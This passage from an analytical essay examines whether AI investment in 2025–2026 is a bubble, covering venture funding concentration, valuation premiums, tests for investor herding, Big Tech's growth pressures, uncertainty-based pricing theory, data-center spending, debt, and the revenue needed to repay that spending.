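A cascade can also last only while results stay hidden. In the dot-com boom, the press judged online stores by their customers and sales until the Christmas season of 1999, when sales doubled or tripled and the stores still made little or no profit. Investors in the largest AI companies now have more than customer and sales figures. Anthropic has published its costs as well as its sales, and newspapers have reported OpenAI's losses. That information would make an unfounded belief about either company hard to sustain. But thousands of smaller AI start-ups publish no accounts, so a cascade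 about them could last much longer.

### How much of the money goes to AI

Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up funding, counted $159 billion of venture investment worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies received $102 billion of it, or 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). That share was up 14 percentage points from a year earlier, while total funding was down 25% from the second quarter.

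Other firms' totals for the same quarter are higher. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The research company CB Insights counted $187.2 billion, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). CB Insights' figure for AI, $103.3 billion, is almost the same as Crunchbase's, but its total is larger, so AI's share is only 55%. Its total may be larger partly because it defines venture investment more broadly. Its list of Europe's biggest deals includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool FC, a football club.

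The definition of an AI company is also loose. Kyle Stanford, PitchBook's research director, points out in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) that AI can be part of many kinds of business. Subscription software companies that PitchBook did not also class as AI received only 7% of American venture money in 2025, the lowest share in a decade. Some of that decline may come from software companies that now describe themselves as AI companies.

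With that caution, PitchBook's American figures show how the shift happened. Each share in this table is the AI amount divided by the total for all venture deals, both taken from Stanford and colleagues.

| Period | Venture money for AI companies | Share of all venture money | Number of AI deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $121.2 billion | 34% | 5,248 |
| 2022 | $84.1 billion | 36% | 5,220 |
| 2023 | $70.6 billion | 42% | 4,965 |
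| 2024 | $115.8 billion | 54% | 5,840 |
| 2025 | $209.0 billion | 65% | 6,827 |
| January to June 2026 | $355.9 billion | 86% | 3,258 |

In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, investment in AI companies fell by 16%, while investment in all other companies fell by 37%. Investors therefore shifted toward AI within a year, but they did so by cutting other investments faster, not by suddenly rushing money into AI.

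The 82.7% share given earlier for the first nine months of 2026 implies that AI's share dropped to roughly 69% in the third quarter. Such swings depend heavily on single deals, such as the $122 billion OpenAI round listed in KPMG's *Q1'26 Venture Pulse* (2026). By CB Insights' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $227 billion in nine months, about a third of global venture funding. Without those two companies, AI's share would have been 57% instead of 71%, which is still more than half, so investors' preference for AI extends well beyond them.

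The money has also moved into larger rounds. In the United States, rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 56.2% of venture money in 2024, 66.9% in 2025 and 87.5% in the first half of 2026. Worldwide, a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each in the third quarter, up from 16 in the second.

Fewer people now make these decisions. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026) counted 9,999 active investors worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 10% fewer than in the previous quarter and the fewest since 2020. Five American venture firms raised 73.1% of that quarter's new commitments, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). If those five firms made the same mistake, it could affect a large part of the market.

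Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that a belief in large bets can also discourage new companies, because a well-funded early entrant looks impossible to beat. The evidence for AI is mixed. The number of AI deals worldwide fell by 21.4% in the first nine months of 2026, while the amount invested nearly tripled. But an estimated 5,674 American start-ups of all kinds raised their first venture round in the first half of the year, putting 2026 on course for a record. AI programming tools have made it cheaper to start a software company, which may outweigh any fear of well-funded competitors.

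### The premium for AI start-ups

Investors pay much more for AI companies than for others at the same stage. Start-ups label their larger funding rounds with letters, beginning with Series A. A company's pre-money valuation is what investors agree it is worth before they add their money. Stanford and colleagues give the median pre-money valuation for deals in the first half of 2026.

| Round | AI companies | Other companies | Ratio |
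|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $83 million | $44 million | 1.9 |
| Series B | $267 million | $134 million | 2.0 |
| Series C | $648 million | $398 million | 1.6 |
| Series D and later | $4,250 million | $644 million | 6.6 |

The median AI company's valuation was also 2.2 times what it had been in its previous round, compared with 1.6 times for other companies.

Copying could produce such a premium. Investors usually price a start-up by looking at what others have paid for similar ones, and Stanford and colleagues write that the largest AI valuations "set comparables across stages." A high price paid by one firm for a large company can therefore raise the price of a small one that shares only the AI label. They add that announced valuations can intensify competition for shares in the most popular AI companies.

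But investors could easily justify paying about twice as much for AI companies without copying one another. In the pricing formula given earlier, raising expected growth from 5% to 7% doubles the price. Investors might well be right to expect that much more growth from early-stage AI companies. The much larger premium at Series D and later is harder to interpret, because the AI companies at that stage may be bigger businesses.

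Anthropic's valuation offers a better comparison because it follows one company over time. Its valuation before new investment rose by 157% in three months, from $350 billion in the February 2026 round to $900 billion in the May round. Its quarterly revenue grew by 144% over roughly the same time, so investors paid roughly the same price per dollar of sales in both rounds. They may have overpaid both times, but the increase seems to have followed the company's sales more than other investors' excitement.

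Sales of second-hand shares are further evidence that investors copy one another. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, companies that last raised money in 2026 trade at no discount to that round's price. The median discount is 4.7% for companies that last raised in 2025, but 54.1% for 2022 and 59.1% for 2021. PitchBook attributes the discounts to buyers having little information about private companies and no recent price to go by. Buyers in that position rely on what the last investor paid, much as people in a cascade rely on the choices of those before them.

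Dina goes too far in saying that the year of the last round is the only difference between two businesses with the same revenue. Prices in 2021 were unusually high, and a company that has raised no money for five years may have tried and failed. According to the *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), 41% of American start-ups worth at least $1 billion had not raised money since at least 2022. Some of them are probably profitable and don't need any, but others may deserve the discount.

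### How to tell copying from shared evidence

A hundred investors who read the same figures about ChatGPT's users could all decide to buy AI shares without knowing about one another. They would put their money into the same companies and bid up the same prices as a herd would. Funding totals, however large, therefore can't show whether investors are copying one another.

The most direct test would use the notes that venture firms write before deciding whether to invest. In a cascade, firms invest despite their own negative assessments once enough others have invested. If firms are instead responding to the same good evidence, their assessments should be positive. Another test could use deals that a prominent firm drops for reasons unrelated to the start-up, such as a conflict of interest. If other investors then leave as well, they were probably relying on the firm's judgment instead of their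 own.

Later investors' reaction to bad news is easier to observe, but it matters whether the news is private or public. An investor in a cascade ignores private bad news, but a little public bad news can make everyone in the cascade change their minds. Under reputational herding, a manager may stay invested even after public bad news, as long as everyone else does. Investors who weigh shared evidence should respond roughly in proportion to how bad the news is.

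Investors' recent reactions to public news look fairly selective. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15% by October 2026, while the newsletter Newcomer estimated that companies renting out computing power for AI need to borrow at about 6%. Firmus, a competitor that had hoped for a $30 billion valuation, canceled its stock listing, but Nscale, another builder of data centers, still filed to list at $35 billion. Investors who charge one company more and turn away another are not copying blindly. But their behavior could look similar for a while after a cascade of copying breaks, and what bond buyers do may not show how venture funds behave.

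The number of deals suggests that enthusiasm for AI did not keep spreading among ordinary funds in 2026. AI companies accounted for 43% of American venture deals in the first half of the year, the same share as in 2025, while the average AI deal grew from about $31 million to $109 million. Copying may have helped AI reach 43% of deals, but the jump in AI's share of the money came from larger checks.

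Some investors and analysts are confident that investors are copying one another. In his 2025 analysis, Stanford considered an AI bubble likely and wrote that "investor envy and fear of missing out" drove much of the investment. As evidence, he cited sharp price increases and a market that divided companies into AI and the rest. Those facts are compatible with envy, but shared optimism would produce them too.

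No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested AI venture deals for herding. The closest is *Herding Toward AI* by Godoy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), which uses employees' profiles to measure how closely companies follow their peers in hiring people with AI skills. Companies that followed their peers and were able to put outside knowledge to use attracted about $630,000 more in capital investment. This suggests that imitation can help such companies attract investment, but it does not show whether the investors were imitating anyone.

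Both theories of copying also fit the largest deals poorly. In the first nine months of 2025, four deals took $77.5 billion, about 31% of American venture money, and Stanford notes that much of the capital came from large technology companies. Those companies don't have limited partners to impress or a next fund to raise. They can also see demand for AI in their own cloud businesses, so they depend less on guessing what other investors know. They may still follow one another, but a more plausible reason is that each fears losing customers to the others.

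## The case that technology companies needed a new growth story

When ChatGPT appeared, the large technology companies that pay for most AI data centers faced maturing markets for smartphones, social media and cloud software, and higher interest rates had ended a decade of cheap borrowing. Two earlier candidates for the next big market, cryptocurrency and the metaverse (a proposed network of virtual worlds), had disappointed. Some critics therefore think companies seized on AI mainly because they needed something to promise investors. This argument fits the slump of 2022 well, but it is less able to explain why companies kept raising their AI spending in 2026, even as investors responded by selling their shares.

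### An industry short of new markets

In *The Rot-Com Bubble* (2024), the technology critic Ed Zitron argued that the industry "might have run out of big, sexy things to sell us." For decades it had found huge new markets, such as search engines, smartphones and cloud computing, and investors came to expect that it always would. Zitron pointed out that only 100 million people came online between 2022 and 2023, the slowest growth in 18 years, and that visits to most of the 100 largest websites had fallen since 2021. In his view, companies responded by pushing products nobody had asked for, and AI was easier to sell to investors than the metaverse because it had "the hint of utility, the scent of a product."

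Zitron wrote this with hindsight, but others had noticed the same problem before ChatGPT came out. Full Stack Economics' *The end of Silicon Valley's 20-year boom*, published in November 2022, argued that the internet was maturing and that investors now wanted profits more than growth. It concluded that "Software will have to eat something else" and predicted years of cost-cutting.

In *Two weak spots in Big Tech economics*, a 2025 post on his blog Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow explains why slower growth would frighten managers. He compares Amazon, whose shares then cost about 38 times its yearly earnings per share, with the retailer Target, at about 13 times. Investors paid more for Amazon because they expected it to grow. Amazon can use its highly valued shares to hire programmers or buy other companies, while Target has to use more cash, which it must get from customers. If growth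 stops and the share price falls, executives who hold shares lose much of their wealth, acquisitions become harder, and employees who receive part of their pay in shares leave. Axios' *Meta's price drop shakes tech's confidence* (2022) predicted that Meta, the owner of Facebook, would struggle to keep employees for this reason.

New shares are not free, even though a company creates them, as Doctorow says, "by typing zeroes into a spreadsheet." If the market values the company correctly, paying someone with $1 billion of new shares costs the existing shareholders $1 billion of future income. Paying in shares is cheap only when investors overvalue them. Doctorow's point about personal wealth doesn't depend on whether shares are overvalued, since executives and employees lose money whenever the share price falls.

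Pluralistic's later post *Three more AI psychoses* (2026) suggests why companies favored untested markets. When Google promised to take customers from Facebook, investors could look up the size of Facebook's business, and Facebook could dispute the claim. But nobody could prove that the metaverse would be small, because its eventual size was unknown.

### What slower growth does to a share price

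The pricing formula given earlier shows how much a growth story can be worth. At a required return of 9%, a drop in expected growth from 5% to 3% lowers the price from 25 to about 16.7 times income. Shareholders lose a third of the value of their shares even though current income has not changed.

A temporary slowdown does far less damage than a permanent one:

| What investors expect | Required return | Price, as a multiple of income | Change in price |
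|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5% forever | 9% | 25.0 | None |
| Growth of 3% for five years, then 5% | 9% | 22.9 | Down 8% |
| Growth of 3% forever | 9% | 16.7 | Down 33% |
| Growth of 3% forever | 10% | 14.3 | Down 43% |

A manager who persuades investors that a permanent slowdown is only a five-year pause therefore raises the share price by 38%, from 16.7 to 22.9 times income, even though the company earns no more in the meantime. The last row adds the effect of higher interest rates, which hit technology companies in 2022 as their growth was slowing.

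With a required return of 9%, the same formula implies that investors expected Amazon to grow by about 6.3% a year forever and Target by 1.5%. The estimate is rough because the published ratios use past earnings, while the formula uses next year's income. But it supports Doctorow's claim that Amazon's shares would fall by about two-thirds if investors began to value it like Target.

Few new products are big enough to matter to companies of this size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of roughly $280 billion in 2022, so growing two percentage points faster would have required almost $6 billion in additional sales in the first year and more in each later year. AI companies can point to wages as a market that large. Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), describes the pitch to investors: an employer replaces a worker with AI, keeps half the salary and gives the other half to the AI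 company.

### The slump of 2022 and 2023

Growth at the large technology companies slowed before ChatGPT's release. Alphabet's revenue growth fell to 6% in the third quarter of 2022, its worst quarter since the pandemic, according to S&P Global (2022). Meta's shares fell nearly 25% in one day that October, bringing their loss for the year to almost 71%. Advisor Perspectives (2022) reported that Goldman Sachs still expected technology companies' sales to grow faster than those of the wider market, but by a much smaller margin than in the previous decade.

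The February 2023 Fox Business article *As big tech's growth and innovation slow, its market dominance endures* found that profits fell in 2022 at Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, while profits at large American companies as a whole rose. All five also had slower revenue growth than the overall market. At times, investors valued some of them much like mature companies, as one would expect if the companies needed a new growth story.

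But some of the slowdown came from the end of the pandemic. People who had worked and shopped online went back to their old habits, and companies that had hired as if the change were permanent had too many employees. Meta had more than 87,000 employees in September 2022, 28% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2023). Technology companies cut about 150,000 jobs in 2022, according to a Layoffs.fyi count cited in The Business Standard's *Big Tech is in crisis. That's exactly what it needed*. Meta cut 11,000 of those jobs in November and announced another 10,000 cuts in March 2023. Layoffs this large are a sign of trouble, but they can't show whether managers expected a permanent slowdown or were correcting a hiring mistake.

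The slump was also much milder than the dot-com crash. Noahpinion's *Turning the page on the Second Tech Boom* noted that the Nasdaq had fallen by about 30% in a year, compared with about 70% after 2000, and that companies outside cryptocurrency had real revenue to fall back on.

Managers first tried to satisfy investors by cutting costs, and it worked. In September 2022, Kantrowitz (2022) wrote in *Big Tech Enters New Era Of Scaled Back Ambitions* that "Wall Street wants profit, not long-term growth." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declared a "year of efficiency" the following February, and the company's shares rose 24% the next day, Fortune (2023) reported. Meta also announced a $40 billion share buyback. Amazon and Google promised investors similar restraint, according to *Mark Zuckerberg calls this the 'Year of Efficiency'* (Bove, 2023). So in early 2023 companies could raise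 their share prices without a new growth story, though they could not keep cutting costs forever.

In the 2010s, low interest rates pushed pension funds and universities to look for higher returns in venture capital, according to Full Stack Economics. Once rates rose, investors in venture funds had safer ways to earn a return, and fewer start-ups reached valuations of $1 billion, as Marketplace (2022) reported. Fund managers therefore had a strong motive to find an exciting market, but venture funding had fallen, so they had less money to invest in one. The slump may have made AI more attractive to them, but it did not provide the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI companies later raised.

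### Cryptocurrency and the metaverse

Critics see cryptocurrency and the metaverse as precursors to the AI boom. Zitron notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2021 that he could not overstate how much of a breakthrough the metaverse was. By 2023 Microsoft had abandoned it for AI. The cryptocurrency boom collapsed in 2022. Doctorow points out that few people bought anything with cryptocurrency even in El Salvador, where the government gave it away and forced shops to accept it.

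The metaverse produced little business for Meta. Reality Labs, the company's virtual-reality division, had $2.2 billion of revenue in 2022, less than 2% of Meta's total, and lost $13.7 billion, according to Fox Business. Doctorow's claim that Facebook spent $1.2 billion on a metaverse product with only 32 users is less reliable, because the report he links to is about Decentraland, a virtual world that Facebook does not own.

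The metaverse is a poor example of a successful growth story, because investors didn't believe it. They objected to Meta's spending, and the share price collapsed while Zuckerberg was promoting the idea. If any vague promise could raise a company's share price, the metaverse should have raised Meta's. Its failure suggests investors want some evidence that people will use a product, even if they are too easily satisfied.

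AI had far more evidence of this kind. In 2025 Doctorow wrote that "hardly anyone uses AI," but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of weekly users. In his 2026 post he put the yearly revenue of all AI companies at no more than $60 billion and called even that figure inflated. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone took in about $27 billion, or $108 billion a year at that rate. These sales make AI very different from a virtual world with few visitors, though they don't prove that investors paid sensible prices.

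### Meta's move from the metaverse to AI

Meta is the best-known case of a company replacing one growth story with another. Zuckerberg renamed Facebook after the metaverse in October 2021. In March 2023, while announcing layoffs, he wrote that "our single largest investment is in advancing AI," CNN (2023) reported. He added that the metaverse remained central to the future of social connection.

In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Meta shareholder Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital asked for this kind of change in an open letter to Zuckerberg. He argued that if Meta spent only $1 billion or $2 billion a year on the metaverse, investors could "focus on the core business and the breakthroughs in AI," according to Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022). The letter supports the view that investors were already looking to AI for growth. But Gerstner also wanted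 Meta to cut its $30 billion in yearly capital spending by at least $5 billion, Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending* reported. In 2026 Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion, more than four times as much as in 2022. Investors' wishes in 2022 cannot explain an increase of that size.

Meta has also kept funding its earlier bet, the metaverse. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the company expected Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, more than in 2022, and about $15 billion in 2027. The division also works on augmented reality, so not all of this money goes to the metaverse. Still, if Meta only wanted a fashionable story for investors, it would have little reason to keep funding an unpopular project.

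Zuckerberg also has less reason than most chief executives to please investors, because he controls a majority of the votes at Meta. Axios predicted in February 2022 that he would keep building the metaverse despite the falling share price, and for most of that year he did. He may have turned to AI as much because of his own ambitions as because of pressure from shareholders.

### Whether the companies were short of growth

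The main published reply to Zitron comes from Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron had called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu, who once worked at Google, compared this with the companies' revenue growth:

| Period | Meta | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16% | 9% | 12% |
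| 2024 | 22% | 14% | 15% |
| 2025 | 22% | 15% | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | 30% | 23% | 18% |

The three companies' operating profits also grew, reaching a combined $355 billion in 2025. Luu also criticizes Zitron for relying on the research firm Similarweb's estimates of website traffic, which Luu considers too inaccurate to show such a decline. Zitron's figures covered only visits through web browsers, although he doubted that counting apps would change much.

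Meta's results show why counting users or visits can be misleading. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of people using its apps each day grew by only 3%, but its revenue grew by 26% because it showed 10% more advertisements and charged 14% more for each one. Doctorow is right that a company with billions of users cannot keep doubling its user count, but it can keep earning more from each user for many years.

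These figures refute the claim that the companies were dying in 2024. They are weaker evidence about 2022, when Meta's sales were falling and nobody knew that growth would return. AI may also have caused part of the recovery. In early 2023 Meta was already using it to target advertisements better, according to ETCentric's *Zuckerberg Reveals 2023 'Year of Efficiency' Mantra for Meta* (2023). At Alphabet, the cloud division accounted for more than 60% of revenue growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Without it, revenue would have grown by about 11% instead of 25%. Alphabet did need a new source of growth to keep expanding so fast, and AI provided one. However, some of the cloud division's sales came from AI companies spending their investors' money.

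Defenders also point out that the companies were highly profitable when they turned to AI. Luu's figures imply that Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft had combined operating profits of about $187 billion in 2022. This shows they did not need AI to survive, but it doesn't rebut Doctorow's argument, which is about growth.

A better reply is that these companies had worked on AI for years. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Altimeter's letter, which Equity Mates quoted, already credited Meta with "industry leading capabilities" in AI. So managers did not take up AI as an unfamiliar replacement for the failed metaverse. But this history doesn't explain why they began to spend so much more on AI after 2022.

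### Why the money went to AI

Weak prospects elsewhere can explain why a company has spare money, but not how it uses that money. A profitable company with few ways to expand can return the money to shareholders, as Meta did with its share buybacks. Money was more plentiful in 2021 than in 2023, and much of it went into cryptocurrency and ordinary software. A shortage of growth would have given companies a reason to promote whatever came next, but it doesn't explain why that was AI.

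ChatGPT's popularity is the most obvious explanation. It gave companies evidence of public interest that they had never had for the metaverse, and it threatened their existing businesses. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, Google released its own chatbot, Bard, to defend its near monopoly in search. Google would have had to respond even if its growth prospects had been excellent. The threat remained in 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and that investors worried AI was taking over searches.

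Investors' reactions in 2026 are the best test of whether companies spend on AI to support their share prices. Fortune (2026) reported that an index of seven large technology companies fell 4.8% in one day in July after Alphabet's results, as investors turned against rising AI spending. In October, Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. The company had spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in three months, more than double a year earlier, and its operations no longer brought in enough cash to cover that spending. Alphabet nevertheless expected its capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

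If managers cared only about the share price, they would have had good reason to cut back, as Meta did in 2023. Doctorow could answer that they are trapped, because by making large cuts they would be admitting that AI will not deliver the promised growth. Alphabet's finances partly support him. In June 2026 it raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares to help pay for its AI expansion. If its share price had been one-third lower, it would have had to sell 50% more shares to raise the same amount, so a high share price was useful to Alphabet in the way he describes. But Alphabet needed the money because it had already committed to spending so much on AI, and fear of losing search and cloud customers to rivals explains that commitment at least as well as a need to impress investors.

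## The case that the spending is a reasonable bet on future demand

Alphabet now spends more on data centers and equipment than its operations bring in, but that could still pay off if enough customers arrive later. On this view, investors are paying for demand that does not exist yet, as railway investors once did, so today's revenue need not justify the boom and investors need not be copying one another. CBS News' *Big Tech is all in on AI* describes a bet that people will eventually pay for AI on a scale that justifies trillions of dollars of investment.

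This argument explains high share prices better than it explains the scale of construction. Shareholders can make very large gains if AI succeeds, so high prices may be reasonable even if the chance of success is small. Lenders earn only interest, however well AI does, and the chips they help pay for may be worth little within a few years.

### How uncertainty raises prices

The finance economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that a company is worth more when investors are less certain how profitable it will be. This follows from the pricing formula given earlier, even though people usually pay less for something risky. In that formula, the price is income divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate. The price rises faster as growth approaches the required return, so good news about growth raises the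 price more than equally bad news lowers it.

If investors require a 9% return and are sure that a company's income will grow by 5% a year, they pay 25 times income. If they think growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the company is worth 16.7 times income in the bad case and 50 times in the good one. The average is 33.3, a third more, although expected growth is still 5%.

| What investors believe about growth | Average growth | Price, as a multiple of income |
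|---|---|---|
| 5% for certain | 5% | 25.0 |
| 3% or 7%, with equal chances | 5% | 33.3 |
| 4% for certain | 4% | 20.0 |
| 3% (four chances in five) or 8% (one in five) | 4% | 33.3 |

In the last row, investors have a four-in-five chance of losing half their money, because the price falls from 33.3 to 16.7 times income if they learn that growth is slow. The starting price is still fair, because the one-in-five chance that it triples offsets the likely loss. A crash in AI shares would therefore not prove that buyers had been foolish.

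The extra value depends heavily on how long the uncertainty lasts. If growth is either 3% or 7% for only ten years and then 5% forever, the average price is 25.3 times income, hardly more than if growth were certain to be 5% throughout. But young companies face a much wider range of outcomes. If a company's income may grow by either 5% or 45% a year for ten years, and by 5% after that, the company is worth about 252 times next year's income, compared with about 117 times if growth were certain to be 25% for those ten years. So the argument is strong for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue has multiplied within a year, and weak for a mature company whose growth might be only slightly higher or lower than expected.

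Uncertain growth also makes share prices more sensitive to interest rates. When the required return rises from 9% to 10%, a company with certain growth of 5% loses 20% of its value. A company that could grow at either 3% or 7% loses 29%, because more of its value lies in the distant future. AI shares should therefore fall more than most when rates rise, as they did in 2026, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

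In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi developed the related idea that share prices can rise and fall as they would in a bubble even if a new technology succeeds. While the technology is small, investors can spread their money widely enough that its failure would barely hurt them. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can no longer avoid the risk, so they demand a higher return and share prices fall, though nobody could have predicted the fall. Pástor and Veronesi found support for this in the spread of American railroads before the Civil War and of the internet in the 1990s.

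The theory's weakness is that enough uncertainty can justify almost any price. Pástor and Veronesi tried to guard against this by checking how much the Nasdaq's prices had swung, since greater uncertainty should cause larger swings. They concluded that the uncertainty needed to explain the 2000 peak was high but plausible, and could also explain the unusual swings. But prices also swing widely in bubbles, so the check can't rule one out.

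The argument doesn't help lenders either. Suppose the company that may be worth 16.7 or 50 times its income has borrowed 20 times its income. If it turns out to be worth 50, the lender gets back 20 and the shareholders keep the other 30. If it turns out to be worth 16.7, the lender gets only 16.7. More uncertainty raises the lender's chance of loss but not its chance of gain, apart from any extra interest it can charge.

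### Useful infrastructure and losing investors

Some economists defend booms even when investors lose money. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez argues that five technological revolutions since the 1770s followed the same pattern. Investors get excited about a new technology and fund far more infrastructure than customers need. After a crash, other businesses use that infrastructure cheaply, often for decades, and society gets most of the benefit in this period.

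William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, made a similar argument in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012). Nobody can calculate the return on a really new technology in advance, so careful investors will finance too little of it. Speculators who hope to sell their shares at a higher price will finance more, including many failures, and society keeps whatever works. Janeway distinguished bubbles by what the money funds and who bears the losses. Shareholders who lose money become poorer, but banks and other lenders that lose money may also stop lending to sound businesses, which can cause a deep recession.

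American investment in communications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000 and then shrank for several quarters, according to 凤凰网's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026). Much of the fiber-optic cable that telephone companies laid in those years carried video and cloud computing for other companies long after its original investors had lost their money.

AI data centers may leave less behind than cable and railway lines, which last for decades. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, economist Servaas Storm argues that AI chips and servers risk becoming economically obsolete within two or three years. The buildings, power lines and cooling systems last much longer, but chips make up a large part of the cost. Nvidia alone sold $89.0 billion of data center products in the three months to late July 2026, according to the Software Strategies Blog. At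 that rate, its annual sales would be $356 billion, nearly half of what the four largest cloud and social media companies plan to spend in 2026, although Nvidia has many other customers.

The theory also fits AI awkwardly. In a 2024 essay, *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez wrote that AI is a development within the information technology revolution that began in the 1970s. Her pattern puts the wild investment near the beginning of a revolution, and she had identified the dot-com boom as that phase of this one. Perez and Janeway also explain only why society might be glad of a boom afterward, which doesn't give a pension fund a reason to pay for it.

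### How much the companies are spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to press reports. Alphabet forecasts $200 billion and Meta roughly $140 billion, which leaves about $400 billion for Amazon and Microsoft. Tech Newsday's *Analysts push back on claims AI is driving the economy* (2026) gave a similar total in February, roughly $700 billion, for a group that also included OpenAI. These totals are approximate because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and its figure includes some leased equipment. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and natural gas, according to the International Energy Agency, as cited by the Software Strategies Blog.

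Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon builds warehouses, and all four companies need servers for email, video, shopping and ordinary cloud customers. Companies also use AI to improve older products. When Meta buys chips to choose better advertisements, the return comes as advertising revenue rather than AI sales. The companies do not publish a clear breakdown of AI and other spending, and the same server can be used for both.

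The research firm Gartner counts only AI infrastructure but includes more companies. It expects them to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, according to *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). 凤凰网 reported a European Central Bank estimate that large American technology companies' capital spending could reach $5.5 trillion by 2030. The estimates differ in scope, but both imply that spending will keep rising well above its 2026 level.

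### Cash flow and debt

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, and the press has reported the same of other companies in the group. Negative free cash flow is normal for a business that is building something large. It differs from a loss because the company still owns what it has bought. But the company can keep spending only as long as its savings last or outsiders provide the difference.

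Profits can look healthy while this is happening. Suppose a chipmaker spends $20 making chips and sells them to a cloud company for $60. The chipmaker records a $40 profit at once, while the cloud company spreads its $60 cost over five years and records an expense of only $12 in the first year. Their combined profits have risen by $28 before any of the cloud company's customers have used the chips. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a complaint by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI companies' profits are "being funded by investors rather than earned from customers." He is right that chipmakers' profits do not prove that the spending will pay off, but they do show that the chipmakers' own customers were willing to pay for the chips.

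More of the money now comes from lenders. Meta raised $27 billion in 2025 by selling bonds through a separate entity, which kept the debt off its balance sheet. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* (2025), it paid one percentage point more in interest for this, or about $270 million a year. Rajiv Jain of the investment firm GQG Partners pointed out that such arrangements tend to appear late in an investment cycle. Meta probably paid the extra interest because it thought visible debt would worry its investors or raise the cost of its other borrowing.

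Nobody has a reliable figure for the total debt. IEEE ComSoc cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that debt will fund up to $7 trillion of AI spending. That seems too high, because Gartner forecasts about $7 trillion of spending on all AI infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and the biggest builders still pay for much of their share from their own profits.

Borrowing became harder in the fall of 2026, when bond yields rose to their highest level in more than 20 years. Dan Greenhaus of Solus Alternative Asset Management, whom Ma quotes in defense of the boom, did not expect that AI companies could finance themselves indefinitely as rates rose. He could not say whether rates had already reached the breaking point or would have to rise another quarter or half a percentage point. CoreWeave's chief executive replied that the company's signed contracts would more than cover its debts.

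### How much revenue would repay the spending

The revenue needed to repay a data center depends mostly on how long its equipment stays useful. The standard formula for repaying a sum in equal yearly amounts is:

yearly cash = spending × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return and n is the number of years the equipment earns money. Gartner uses a return of 12%. The formula gives $205 billion a year for $740 billion and five years of use. The owners also have to pay for electricity, staff and repairs. If these take 40% of revenue (an assumption, since the true share varies), the owners need revenue of $342 billion a year to have $205 billion left.

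| Useful life | Cash needed each year, 8% return | Cash needed each year, 12% return | Revenue needed each year, 12% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $287 billion | $308 billion | $513 billion |
| 5 years | $185 billion | $205 billion | $342 billion |
| 10 years | $110 billion | $131 billion | $218 billion |

If the equipment lasts five years, accepting a return of 8% instead of 12% lowers the required cash by only a tenth. Making the equipment last five years instead of three lowers the required cash by a third. If a quarter of the spending is not for AI, AI needs to bring in a quarter less than the table shows.

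The interest rate matters more to companies that depend on lenders. The newsletter Newcomer thought firms like CoreWeave needed to borrow at 6%. At that rate, a company must earn $23.70 a year for five years on every $100 of equipment. At 15%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October, it would have to earn $29.80, about a quarter more, from the same customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate, so their revenue would have to roughly triple to reach $342 billion. That would take nine months if their combined revenue grew by 47% a quarter, the rate Anthropic reported for the third quarter, but OpenAI's sales have since stalled. Not all of this revenue reaches the owners of data centers, because the two companies spend part of it on staff and research. However, the total also leaves out AI sold by Google, Microsoft and others.

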